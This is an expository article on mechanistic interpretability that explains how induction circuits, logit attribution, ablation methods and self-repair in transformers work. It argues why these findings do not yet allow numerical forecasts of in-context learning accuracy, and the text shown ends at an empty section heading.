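# Why circuit findings do not yet yield numerical forecasts of in-context behavior

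## Circuits, in-context learning and what a numerical forecast would be

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behavior that comes from examples or other material in the prompt, while the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training has set) stay as they were. Suppose someone types three lines:

```
sea -> mer
bread -> pain
dog ->
```

Most current models will continue with "chien", though the word "French" does not appear in the prompt. Researchers call the worked examples "shots" and the number of them N, so here N is 2.

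Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a network that produce behavior like this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. For in-context learning, prediction means forecasting a behavioral magnitude, such as the model's accuracy with 16 shots or the number of shots it takes for its answer to switch from its usual one to the one in the examples. Researchers have become fairly good at finding the parts of a model that take part in learning from the prompt, but they have rarely derived a behavioral magnitude from those parts in advance, least of all for the largest models.

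### Two ways to measure learning from the prompt

The French example doesn't show how much the model learned from the prompt, since the word pairs may only have indicated which of its existing skills to use. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, avoid this problem by using arbitrary labels. They give a model a dozen sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints. The model then has to label a new sentence. Training could not have tied "foo" to pleasant sentences, so the mapping has to come from the prompt.

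One common measure of in-context learning is a model's score on a specific task after a few examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how far the loss, the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability, falls as a text goes on. The score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. With this score, Olsson and colleagues did not have to choose a task, but they acknowledge that it does not isolate any particular behavior. This limits its use for forecasting, because nobody can convert a fall in average loss into an accuracy on sentence labeling, and most of their evidence about induction (described below) concerns the loss.

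### A transformer in outline

Almost every current language model is a transformer. The outline here follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. The streams then pass through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B, one of the models Gao and Gao studied), and each layer reads from the streams and adds its output to them.

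Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at that position and each earlier one. It scores every key against the query, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, applies a linear map, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, and the values determine what information is carried. The MLP works on one position at a time. It maps the stream there onto a large set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and writes the result back into the stream.

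After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which yields a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because all components write to the stream by addition, the logit of a token t splits into a sum:

logit(t) = (starting vector + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP layers) · u(t)

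Here u(t) is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to t. The sum is exact only if we hold fixed the rescaling that a transformer applies to the stream before unembedding it. This matters little for a single prompt. When Gao and Gao added up the contributions of all heads and MLP layers to the answer's logit, the total came within 0.05 nats of the model's actual logit (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms).

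Even when the logit is written as a sum, forecasting is difficult because each term depends on the outputs of earlier components and probabilities do not rise in proportion to logits.

### Induction, step by step

When token B immediately follows token A in a text and A appears again later (A B ... A), the natural continuation is B. Olsson and colleagues describe how two attention heads in different layers produce this continuation.

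The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from B to the token before it, A, and adds a record of A to the stream at B. That stream then carries both the identity of B and the fact that A came before it. At the second A, the query of the induction head, in the later layer, amounts to "a position that A precedes". The key at B matches because of that record, so most of the attention weight lands on B. The value then carries the identity of B into the stream at the second A, and the unembedding matrix turns it into a higher logit for B. A one-layer model has no earlier layer in which to add the record, and the same group found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

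The rule holds whatever A and B are, so it works on sequences that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). This definition requires the head's effect on that logit to be positive but doesn't specify its size.

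Literal induction can't correctly complete "dog ->". The last token is the arrow, and the earlier arrows were followed by "mer" and "pain", so plain copying would produce the wrong French word. Olsson and colleagues conjecture that larger models contain looser versions of induction, in which the earlier pair need only resemble the current one, and that these account for most in-context learning. Their evidence is weaker for large models, where it is mainly correlational. In small models without MLP layers, they could remove the induction heads and measure the drop in in-context learning.

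### Components, circuits, features and ablation

A component is any part of a model that researchers can study on its own, and the number of components depends heavily on how finely they divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five models of two to four billion parameters. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components if these are attention heads and MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are single MLP neurons.

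A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that someone claims carries out a given behavior. The induction pair is about the smallest. The circuit that Gao and Gao describe for foo/bar labeling in Qwen3-4B is much larger. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the residual stream at its label. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend at the end of the prompt to the labels whose class matches the new sentence, and copy them. They describe the readers as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. About two dozen other heads, which they call brakes, push against whichever label came last. A signal from the early layers lets the readers work only once some label has repeated.

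A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers that flow through it on a given input) that researchers take to stand for one concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, add that a feature's activation should predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles and they overlap. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since single neurons can also respond to several concepts when the model has enough dimensions.

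Ablation is the standard test of whether a component matters. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, runs the rest of the model, and records the change in a chosen measure, such as the logit of the right answer or the accuracy over many prompts. A circuit is necessary for a behavior if ablating it damages the behavior, and sufficient if the behavior survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Ablating any large set of components does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with that of a random set of the same size and makeup.

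### Four levels of claim

Suppose a model sorts customer messages under four invented labels after seeing examples in its prompt, and a researcher has singled out three heads, P, Q and R. The heads and numbers in this example are hypothetical. The researcher could claim any of the following.

| Level | The claim | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which components matter | P, Q and R take part in the sorting | Ablating them does no more than ablating random heads |
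| Direction | P and Q push toward the right label, R pushes against it | Accuracy falls when R alone goes |
| Rank | Losing P costs more than losing Q | Losing Q costs more |
| Size | With 16 shots accuracy will be 70%, and without the three heads 45% | Accuracy turns out to be 85% and 80% |

The claim "These heads support the task" belongs mainly in the top row and slightly in the second. Only the bottom row gives a behavioral magnitude, and that prediction can be wrong even when the other three are right. For example, if the accuracies were 85% and 80%, the heads would still matter, have an effect in the direction the researcher expected, and come in the right order.

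Barez and colleagues recommend separate measures of rank and size for testing an interpretability method. The first is the correlation between the method's importance scores and the effects of ablation, and the second is the average absolute difference between them. If a method scores three heads 1, 2 and 3, and the true effects are 10, 20 and 30 points of accuracy, the correlation is perfect but the average error is 18 points. Multiplying every score by ten would correct the error, but a researcher can learn that factor only by measuring some effects, and it may not be the same for the next set of prompts.

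A forecast also has to come before the experiment. Anyone can remove heads P, Q and R, run the model on a few hundred prompts and report 45%, but that is a measurement, and the result would have been the same without any theory of what the heads do.

### What a bridge from circuit to number needs

To derive a forecast such as "70% at 16 shots" from a circuit, a researcher would need a complete account of the components, a rule for how they combine, a rule for predicting behavior from logits, and reason to believe all of this holds on new prompts.

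A circuit is hard to describe completely when many parts each contribute a little. In Gao and Gao's study, no head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer's logit, so an answer worth 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When they flipped the class of a sentence, about 60% of the resulting change passed through the readers, and the rest took other paths. They report that the heads they name reproduce the behavior alone, but there are well over a hundred of these heads, and a few readers with amplified outputs could not replace the rest.

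The contributions also interact. Each reader in that circuit splits a roughly fixed amount of attention among the labels that match the new sentence, so six examples of a class do not have six times the effect of one. Self-repair also complicates ablation, because later components can partly make up for a missing one.

Forecasting behavior also requires a step from logits to the model's answers. Gao and Gao score each prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. But accuracy depends only on the share of prompts with a margin above zero. If every margin rose by half a nat, accuracy would rise only by the share of prompts whose margins had been less than half a nat below zero. So even a perfect forecast of the average margin would not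 determine accuracy.

Gao and Gao have one of the more encouraging results on new prompts. They wrote a formula for the attention that each reader head pays to the matching labels, given the number of matching labels, the total number of labels and a baseline, with two constants per head that the data can determine. Constants fitted on twelve-example prompts correctly predicted attention on a second set of prompts, with one example per class, in both Qwen and Llama models, but they failed on prompts with more examples. A forecast of a learning curve would have to extend to those longer prompts, and it would have to predict accuracy, which is several steps removed from attention.

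### What published circuits usually deliver

Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to the middle of 2026, write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it "typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance". They cite no study for that range, so it is best taken as expert judgment. Even if the range is right, it describes variation over the prompts that were tested and doesn't give the expected error of a forecast of future accuracy. They add that most discovery methods trace the computation behind a single output token, and that behavior spanning many tokens remains hard to analyze.

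Li and Subramani's results also cast some doubt on the top row of the table. They extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to multiple-choice questions, using 1,000 examples of each. The circuits were consistent at the level of heads and MLP layers. With one discovery method, the median share of an example's circuit that recurred in at least half of the examples was 88.6%. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. With the same method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped at 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped at 0.56. The six tasks did not include labeling from examples, so these figures bear on circuit discovery in general.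 They do mean that the list of components a forecast would start from can depend more on the choice of method than on the task.

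## How a component's output becomes a probability

Even with the right list of components for a task, a forecast would require calculations to get from each component's output to a logit, from logits to a probability, and from the probabilities of single tokens to an answer that can be graded. Some of these calculations are exact, but others are exact only for a run the researcher has already observed, so they help little with forecasting.

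### Splitting a logit into contributions

Let r be the residual stream at the last position after the last layer, and let c1, c2 and so on be the starting vector and the component outputs that add up to it. Before unembedding, GPT-2 rescales r with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 and many other models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The subtraction and the learned constants that come with these operations are linear, so researchers fold them into the unembedding matrix. That leaves the division:

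logit(t) = r · w(t) / S(r) = c1 · w(t) / S(r) + c2 · w(t) / S(r) + ...

Here w(t) is the folded column of the unembedding matrix for token t, and S(r) is the denominator, a single number that depends on the whole stream. LayerNorm also adds a constant that is the same on every prompt. Direct logit attribution treats each term of this sum as one component's contribution to the logit, with S(r) fixed at its value in the run being analyzed. For that run, the contributions add up exactly.

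A single logit has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) therefore subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. It splits into contributions in the same way, and a component that raises both logits equally contributes nothing to it.

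### What two logits are worth

Softmax exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their total. If a and b are the only possible answers and d is a's logit minus b's, the probability of a is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) and the odds of a against b are exp(d). The table shows the effect of a head that adds 2 logits in favor of a.

| Logit difference before | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in points | Odds before | Odds after |
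| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 10.1 | 0.018 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 38.1 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 1.6 | 54.6 | 403 |

The head multiplies the odds by about 7.4 in each row, but the gain in probability varies by a factor of more than twenty. To convert the head's 2-logit contribution into a change in probability, a researcher has to know d, the sum of all the other components' contributions. So a partial circuit doesn't give a partial forecast of the probability, because the effect of the known components on the probability depends on the missing ones.

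When a token's probability is already near 100%, a large increase in its logit barely changes the probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in Llama 2, gives the example of raising a token from 99% to 99.9999%, which takes another 9.22 logits but adds less than one percentage point.

With a full vocabulary, the odds between two tokens are still exactly exp(d), where d is the difference between their logits. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of 3.5 between two names, and a difference of that size makes the first name about 33 times as probable as the second. The first name's own probability also depends on the logits of every other token in the vocabulary.

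The choice between logits and probabilities can change which components a study finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". They used activation patching, in which they ran the model on a corrupted prompt, copied in one head's output from the run on the clean prompt, and recorded the change. Two heads in this model lower the logit of the right name. On the corrupted prompts the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, and the threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 0.022 and went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor, and Zhang and Nanda found both heads when they used it.

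Heimersheim and Nanda give a more general reason for working with logit differences. A head that always subtracts one logit from any name that has appeared twice will shift the difference by 1 on every such prompt, whatever the other components do, but its effect on probability will vary. They say that most patching effects are roughly linear and additive in logits, with exceptions such as a component whose output depends on the current logit difference.

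In the preprint *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) tries to split the probability itself among layers. The method applies the final normalization, unembedding and softmax to the residual stream after each chosen layer, and credits that layer with the change in probability since the previous chosen layer. These changes add up exactly to the total change from a baseline. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct named Hanoi as the capital of Vietnam, the method credited the last layer with 0.59 of the probability of the token "anoi".

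The split is exact, but the credits depend on the order of the components. If two heads each add 2 logits and d starts at −4, the first gets 0.10 of probability and the second gets 0.38. Nguyen also concedes that credits which sum exactly cannot include a layer's effect through later layers. The preprint proposes an ablation test of the method but reports no results. As it stands, the method describes a probability that the model has already produced, and gives no rule for calculating what the probability would be if a component changed.

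### The shared denominator

Removing a component c changes the stream from r to r − c, and therefore changes the denominator from S to some S'. Every other contribution is now divided by a different number. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the result for a head in the last layer, when no later component can react:

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) · original logit + (S/S') · change in the head's own contribution

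Suppose the token's logit is 15, the head's contribution is 0.5 and S/S' is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, compared with the 0.5 given by direct logit attribution. The 2% change in the denominator offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it scales the whole logit, of which the head supplied only a small part.

S' is usually smaller than S. Rushing and Nanda suggest this happens because components tend to write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the stream. They measured S/S' for a head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. Zeroing a helpful contribution from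 another head in that model's last layer sometimes raised the logit of the right token.

The usual way to make layer normalization linear is to freeze its denominator. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that treating the standard deviation as a constant, rather than as a function of the input, makes the operation linear without changing the result of the run. This holds only for the original run. When a component is removed, the real model recomputes the standard deviation, while the frozen formula still divides by the old one, so the two can give different logits.

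Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of the error. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences, they compared direct logit attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and let the denominator respond. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then replaced the denominators with constants, one at a time, while training the model a little further. In the resulting model the discrepancy was zero, so the denominator accounted for all of it. Removing the normalization from GPT-2 XL, the largest model they treated, raised its loss by only about 0.03. But that model has just 1.5 billion parameters, and the 49% may not carry over to a modern one.

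The altered models were also overconfident, partly because of a kind of neuron that direct logit attribution misses. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons, in GPT-2 Small and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, that write mostly in directions the unembedding matrix ignores. They contribute almost nothing directly to any logit, but they change the length of the residual stream and therefore the normalization denominator, which spreads out or sharpens the whole distribution without changing the top token. When Baroni and colleagues ablated three such neurons, the loss rose in GPT-2 Medium but didn't change in the version without normalization.

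### Direct and total effects

This section has so far treated the outputs of later components as fixed. In a real ablation, those components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. McGrath and colleagues use two definitions from causal inference to distinguish these cases. Let u be the prompt, Y the quantity of interest (here a logit), Z the component, and z' the value the researcher forces on it. Let M be all the other components, and m(u) the values they normally take on u. The notation do(...) marks what the researcher sets.

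```
total effect  = Y(u | do(Z = z'))            - Y(u)
direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z', M = m(u)))  - Y(u)
```

An ablation measures the total effect. Direct logit attribution gives the direct effect (with the sign reversed, if the ablation sets the output to zero) if the denominator is held fixed. McGrath and colleagues hold it fixed in their derivation. Baroni and colleagues let it vary, so their 49% is the gap between two definitions of "direct effect". Any forecast that uses the term has to specify which definition applies.

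Only components that write at the last position have a direct effect on the next token. In the induction pair, the previous-token head writes at an earlier position, so its direct effect on the answer is zero, although induction fails without it. In Gao and Gao's circuit, the roughly twenty heads that record each sentence's class at its label also have no direct effect on the answer. They influence it only through later heads that use the record.

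The output of later heads does not change in proportion to their input, partly because attention weights come from a softmax of their own. If a head attends to twelve labels with equal scores, each label gets a weight of 0.08. If an earlier component then raises one label's score by 2, its weight rises to 0.40. Two more increases of 2 raise it to 0.83 and then 0.97. The three equal increases in score add 0.32, 0.43 and 0.14 to the weight, and each takes weight away from the other eleven labels.

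MLP neurons introduce thresholds. A neuron might output nothing until its input exceeds 1, and the excess after that. If two heads feed it 0.8 each, it outputs 0.6, and removing either head brings the output to zero. Each head therefore has a total effect of −0.6 through this neuron. The two effects sum to −1.2, but removing both heads lowers the output by only 0.6, so adding up single ablations overstates the loss. In other arrangements, such as when either head alone would have been enough, it understates the loss.

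Zhang and Nanda found that the effects of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL are not additive on prompts that ask for facts. They restored the outputs of several neighboring layers at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. They measured these effects in probability, so the final softmax probably accounts for some of the excess, but they also report that joint patching typically gave at least 20% more than the sum across their combinations of metrics and corruption methods.

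Attribution patching estimates a component's total effect with little compute. It multiplies the change in the component's output by the slope of the model's output with respect to it, which is exact only if everything in between is linear. Normalization isn't the main source of error. Baroni and colleagues tested the method on the residual stream of a GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, using 480 prompts of the John-and-Mary kind, and found no improvement, though many researchers had expected one. Baroni's team attributes the error to other nonlinearities, and the attention softmax and the MLPs are the obvious candidates. Self-repair can also make the total effect smaller than the direct one.

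### Back from logits to answers

Logit differences nearly add up across components, but they do not directly measure how often the model will be right. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities for this reason. Logits show which components demote an answer, and probabilities show whether a change favors that answer or lifts the whole vocabulary. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a logit difference can improve because the wrong answer's logit fell, which will happen when a patch merely damages the model and flattens its predictions.

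The model answers correctly when the right answer's margin over the wrong one is above zero, so a head's effect on accuracy depends on what the rest of the model contributes. If four heads each add 0.5 to the margin and the rest of the model contributes −1.8, the margin is 0.2, and removing any one head flips the answer, so each looks indispensable. If the rest contributes −0.4 instead, the margin is 1.6, and the same heads look useless because removing any one changes nothing. Over many prompts, accuracy also depends on how much the margin varies. If margins are normally distributed with a mean of 1, accuracy is 69% when the standard deviation is 2 and 98% when it is 0.5. Direct logit attribution on a few typical prompts gives neither the mean nor the standard deviation for new ones.

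Most answers are also longer than one token. The probability of a sequence is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, as Ferrando and colleagues write in their primer. A 20-token answer has a probability of 0.36 if each token has a probability of 0.95, and 0.82 if each has 0.99. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 is a shift of about 1.65 in log-odds, less than the head in the table contributed. So an effect that adds four percentage points to the probability of one token can more than double the probability of the whole answer if it recurs at every token. It may not recur, because each of the 20 positions has its own residual stream, denominator and list of contributions.

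Small errors in a per-token forecast compound over the length of an answer. If the true probability of each token is 0.95 and the forecast is 0.96, the forecast for a 20-token answer is 44% instead of 36%. Multiplying the probabilities this way applies when the model draws each token at random according to its probability. If it always takes the most probable token, a probability of 0.95 for the intended token at every step produces the intended answer every time. If a grader accepts several wordings, the probability of a right answer is the sum of the products for all of them.

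Averaging per-token probabilities over prompts also distorts the result. If half the prompts have a per-token probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.91, the average is 0.95. The model completes 48% of the 20-token answers correctly, whereas a probability of 0.95 on every token would give 36%.

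## Ablation experiments and self-repair

A natural way to measure a component's contribution is to remove it and see how far the right answer's logit falls. If a head adds 1.5 logits to the right answer, removing it should lower that logit by 1.5, or more if later components relied on the head. The measured drop is often much smaller, because later parts of the model respond to the removal in ways that offset some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

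### What goes in the component's place

Researchers ablate a head by overwriting its output, and the result depends on the replacement. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) reports that this gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small. It points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant.

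They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. In their task, the model reads a John-and-Mary sentence and should name the person who has appeared only once. The reference prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the averages kept the grammatical information but not which name was repeated.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt. The replacement is a value the head actually produces, but any single one may help or hurt by chance, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

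These methods can disturb the same component by very different amounts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows this with pairs of true and false statements. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the paper's scale, +1 is the neuron's normal value for the prompt, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. For the true statement, replacing the activation with the average, 2, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as the neuron's value on the false statement. A resampled value could give almost any dose, depending on the prompt it came from. The dose also varies between pairs of statements, so even a single method disturbs the neuron by different amounts within one experiment.

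### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 Small that attend to the right name and copy it to the output, and called them name movers. They expected the model to fail when they ablated all three at once, but the average logit difference between the two names, normally 3.56, fell by only 5%.

They then searched the damaged model for heads with a direct effect on the output and found new ones. They labeled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two mostly tracked the subject of the sentence. Wang's team suspected that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might favor redundancy.

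McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in a model trained without dropout, the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model with the Chinchilla design mentioned earlier. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a named player plays, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The unembedding-based measure is what the layer writes directly to the logit of the model's top answer (its direct effect). The ablation-based measure is the change in that logit after resample ablation (its total effect). The ablation-based measure was smaller for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be larger because ablation should remove the layer's own contribution and also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

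McGrath's team recomputed every layer's direct effect after an ablation. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution when an earlier one was removed, which they named the hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. When the team ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Past layer 13, a line fitted to compensation against direct effect always had a slope below one, so the repair was partial on average.

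### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

Whole layers are large things to remove, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time in Pythia-1B, using resample ablation on one million tokens of The Pile, the text on which the Pythia models were trained. They also tested other models up to Llama-7B. Their measure is:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

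If ablating a head lowers its direct effect by 1.5 logits but the measured logit falls by only 0.6, self-repair is −0.6 − (−1.5) = 0.9, so the rest of the model compensated for 60% of the loss. If the logit instead fell by 2, self-repair would be −0.5. Rushing and Nanda treat such negative values as breakage later in the network. If the logit rose by 0.2, self-repair would be 1.7, more than the direct effect lost.

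Most heads have a sizable direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head they also averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed repair in every model they tested, but the repair was incomplete and its amount varied between heads.

Results on single tokens varied even more. For the same head in Pythia-410M, the logit fell by about the full direct effect on some tokens, hardly changed on others, and rose on others. For one head with large direct effects, those effects did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda conclude that a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is false. They also mention, without measurements, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. If that is right, ablation may be more reliable for the induction part of in-context learning than for the John-and-Mary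 task.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the shrinking of the normalization denominator, described above, and put its share at around 30%, but this figure is uncertain. They calculated the repair from normalization as a fraction of the head's direct effect, capped between 0 and 100% on each token, but in their introduction they list 30% as a possible fraction of the self-repair. In the example above, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.45 logits, and 30% of the repair would be 0.27. Without the cap, extreme values dominated the averages, and they advise reading the figure only as a sign that the mechanism exists.

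Another part of the self-repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer. Suppose an early head adds 1 logit to an answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined.

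The neurons responsible for self-repair change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also made small changes that largely canceled out. To predict the repair on a new prompt, a researcher would have to predict which neurons will respond.

### Is repair an artifact of the ablation?

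Rushing and Nanda, who study self-repair, caution that an ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce and that training did not prepare it for, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Repair through normalization fits this description because it is a side effect of dividing by a smaller number and is strongest when the head's output is set to zero.

Resample ablation partly answers the objection, because the replacement values lie within the head's normal range and repair still appears. But those values can be abnormal in combination with the model's other activations, for example when a head's output on a recipe is inserted while the model processes a legal contract.

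Self-repair seems to depend on which components are removed, not just on the size of the disturbance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small. They scored each head by how much the effect of ablating it grew once the three name movers were gone, and a known backup head outscored another head about 94% of the time. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the shift in the model's output. When they removed these sets instead, the figure was 40%, no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model, where compensation depended on what the missing block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

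Some of the behavior behind repair also appears without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers write to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven families of open models, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's output over much of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. The pattern developed during pretraining, and a layer's correction was stronger when the previous layer's output was stronger. If a layer is removed, the next one has less to correct, and an ablation study would count the difference as repair. This can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern.

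Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is opposition that was there all along. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They set the core to different doses and measured how much each of 81 later units (neurons and other directions computed from the weights) contributed to the right verdict. Within the normal range of doses, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

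contribution = own part + γ × dose

Suppose a unit's own part is 1 and its γ is −2. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, it contributes −1, working against the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes +1. This change would appear in an ablation study as 2 logits of repair, although the unit follows the same rule at both doses. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but swaps between matched statements don't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way other ablations do.

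This evidence makes it unlikely that ablation creates repair from nothing. It doesn't show how often a later component takes over the ablated component's job and how often it only stops opposing that component. Ahmad's team chose units whose weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the high share of opposing units may not be typical.

### Larger and newer models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured repair in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The task was again to pick the right name. They zeroed the strongest heads that copy the right name, choosing the number of heads so that each model lost a similar direct contribution, and measured the drop in the logit difference on 2,000 new prompts. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

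| Model | Direct contribution removed (logits) | Drop in logit difference | Share repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models did slightly better after the ablation, while about two thirds of the damage remained in the two largest. Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the difference to copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. When the promotion weakens, so does the suppression, which offsets some of the loss. These heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so weaker suppression can offset less of the loss in the largest model.

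The 12-billion-parameter model still had backup heads. Holding the outputs of selected backups at their normal values increased the drop from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. But covering 90% of the positive response took 34 heads in this model, compared with only one in the 1-billion-parameter model.

The trend comes from one templated task and from zero ablation, the method most open to the artifact objection. Reducing the same kind of heads to 4-bit precision, which leaves them running, gave a similar trend. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output was 55% in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. The OPT family of models also showed less repair at larger sizes. Still, the trend can't be extended to every task, since McGrath's 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70% after the loss of whole attention layers, more than twice the share in Pythia-6.9B. Nobody appears to have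 published a comparable measurement of a frontier model.

### From ablations to a forecast

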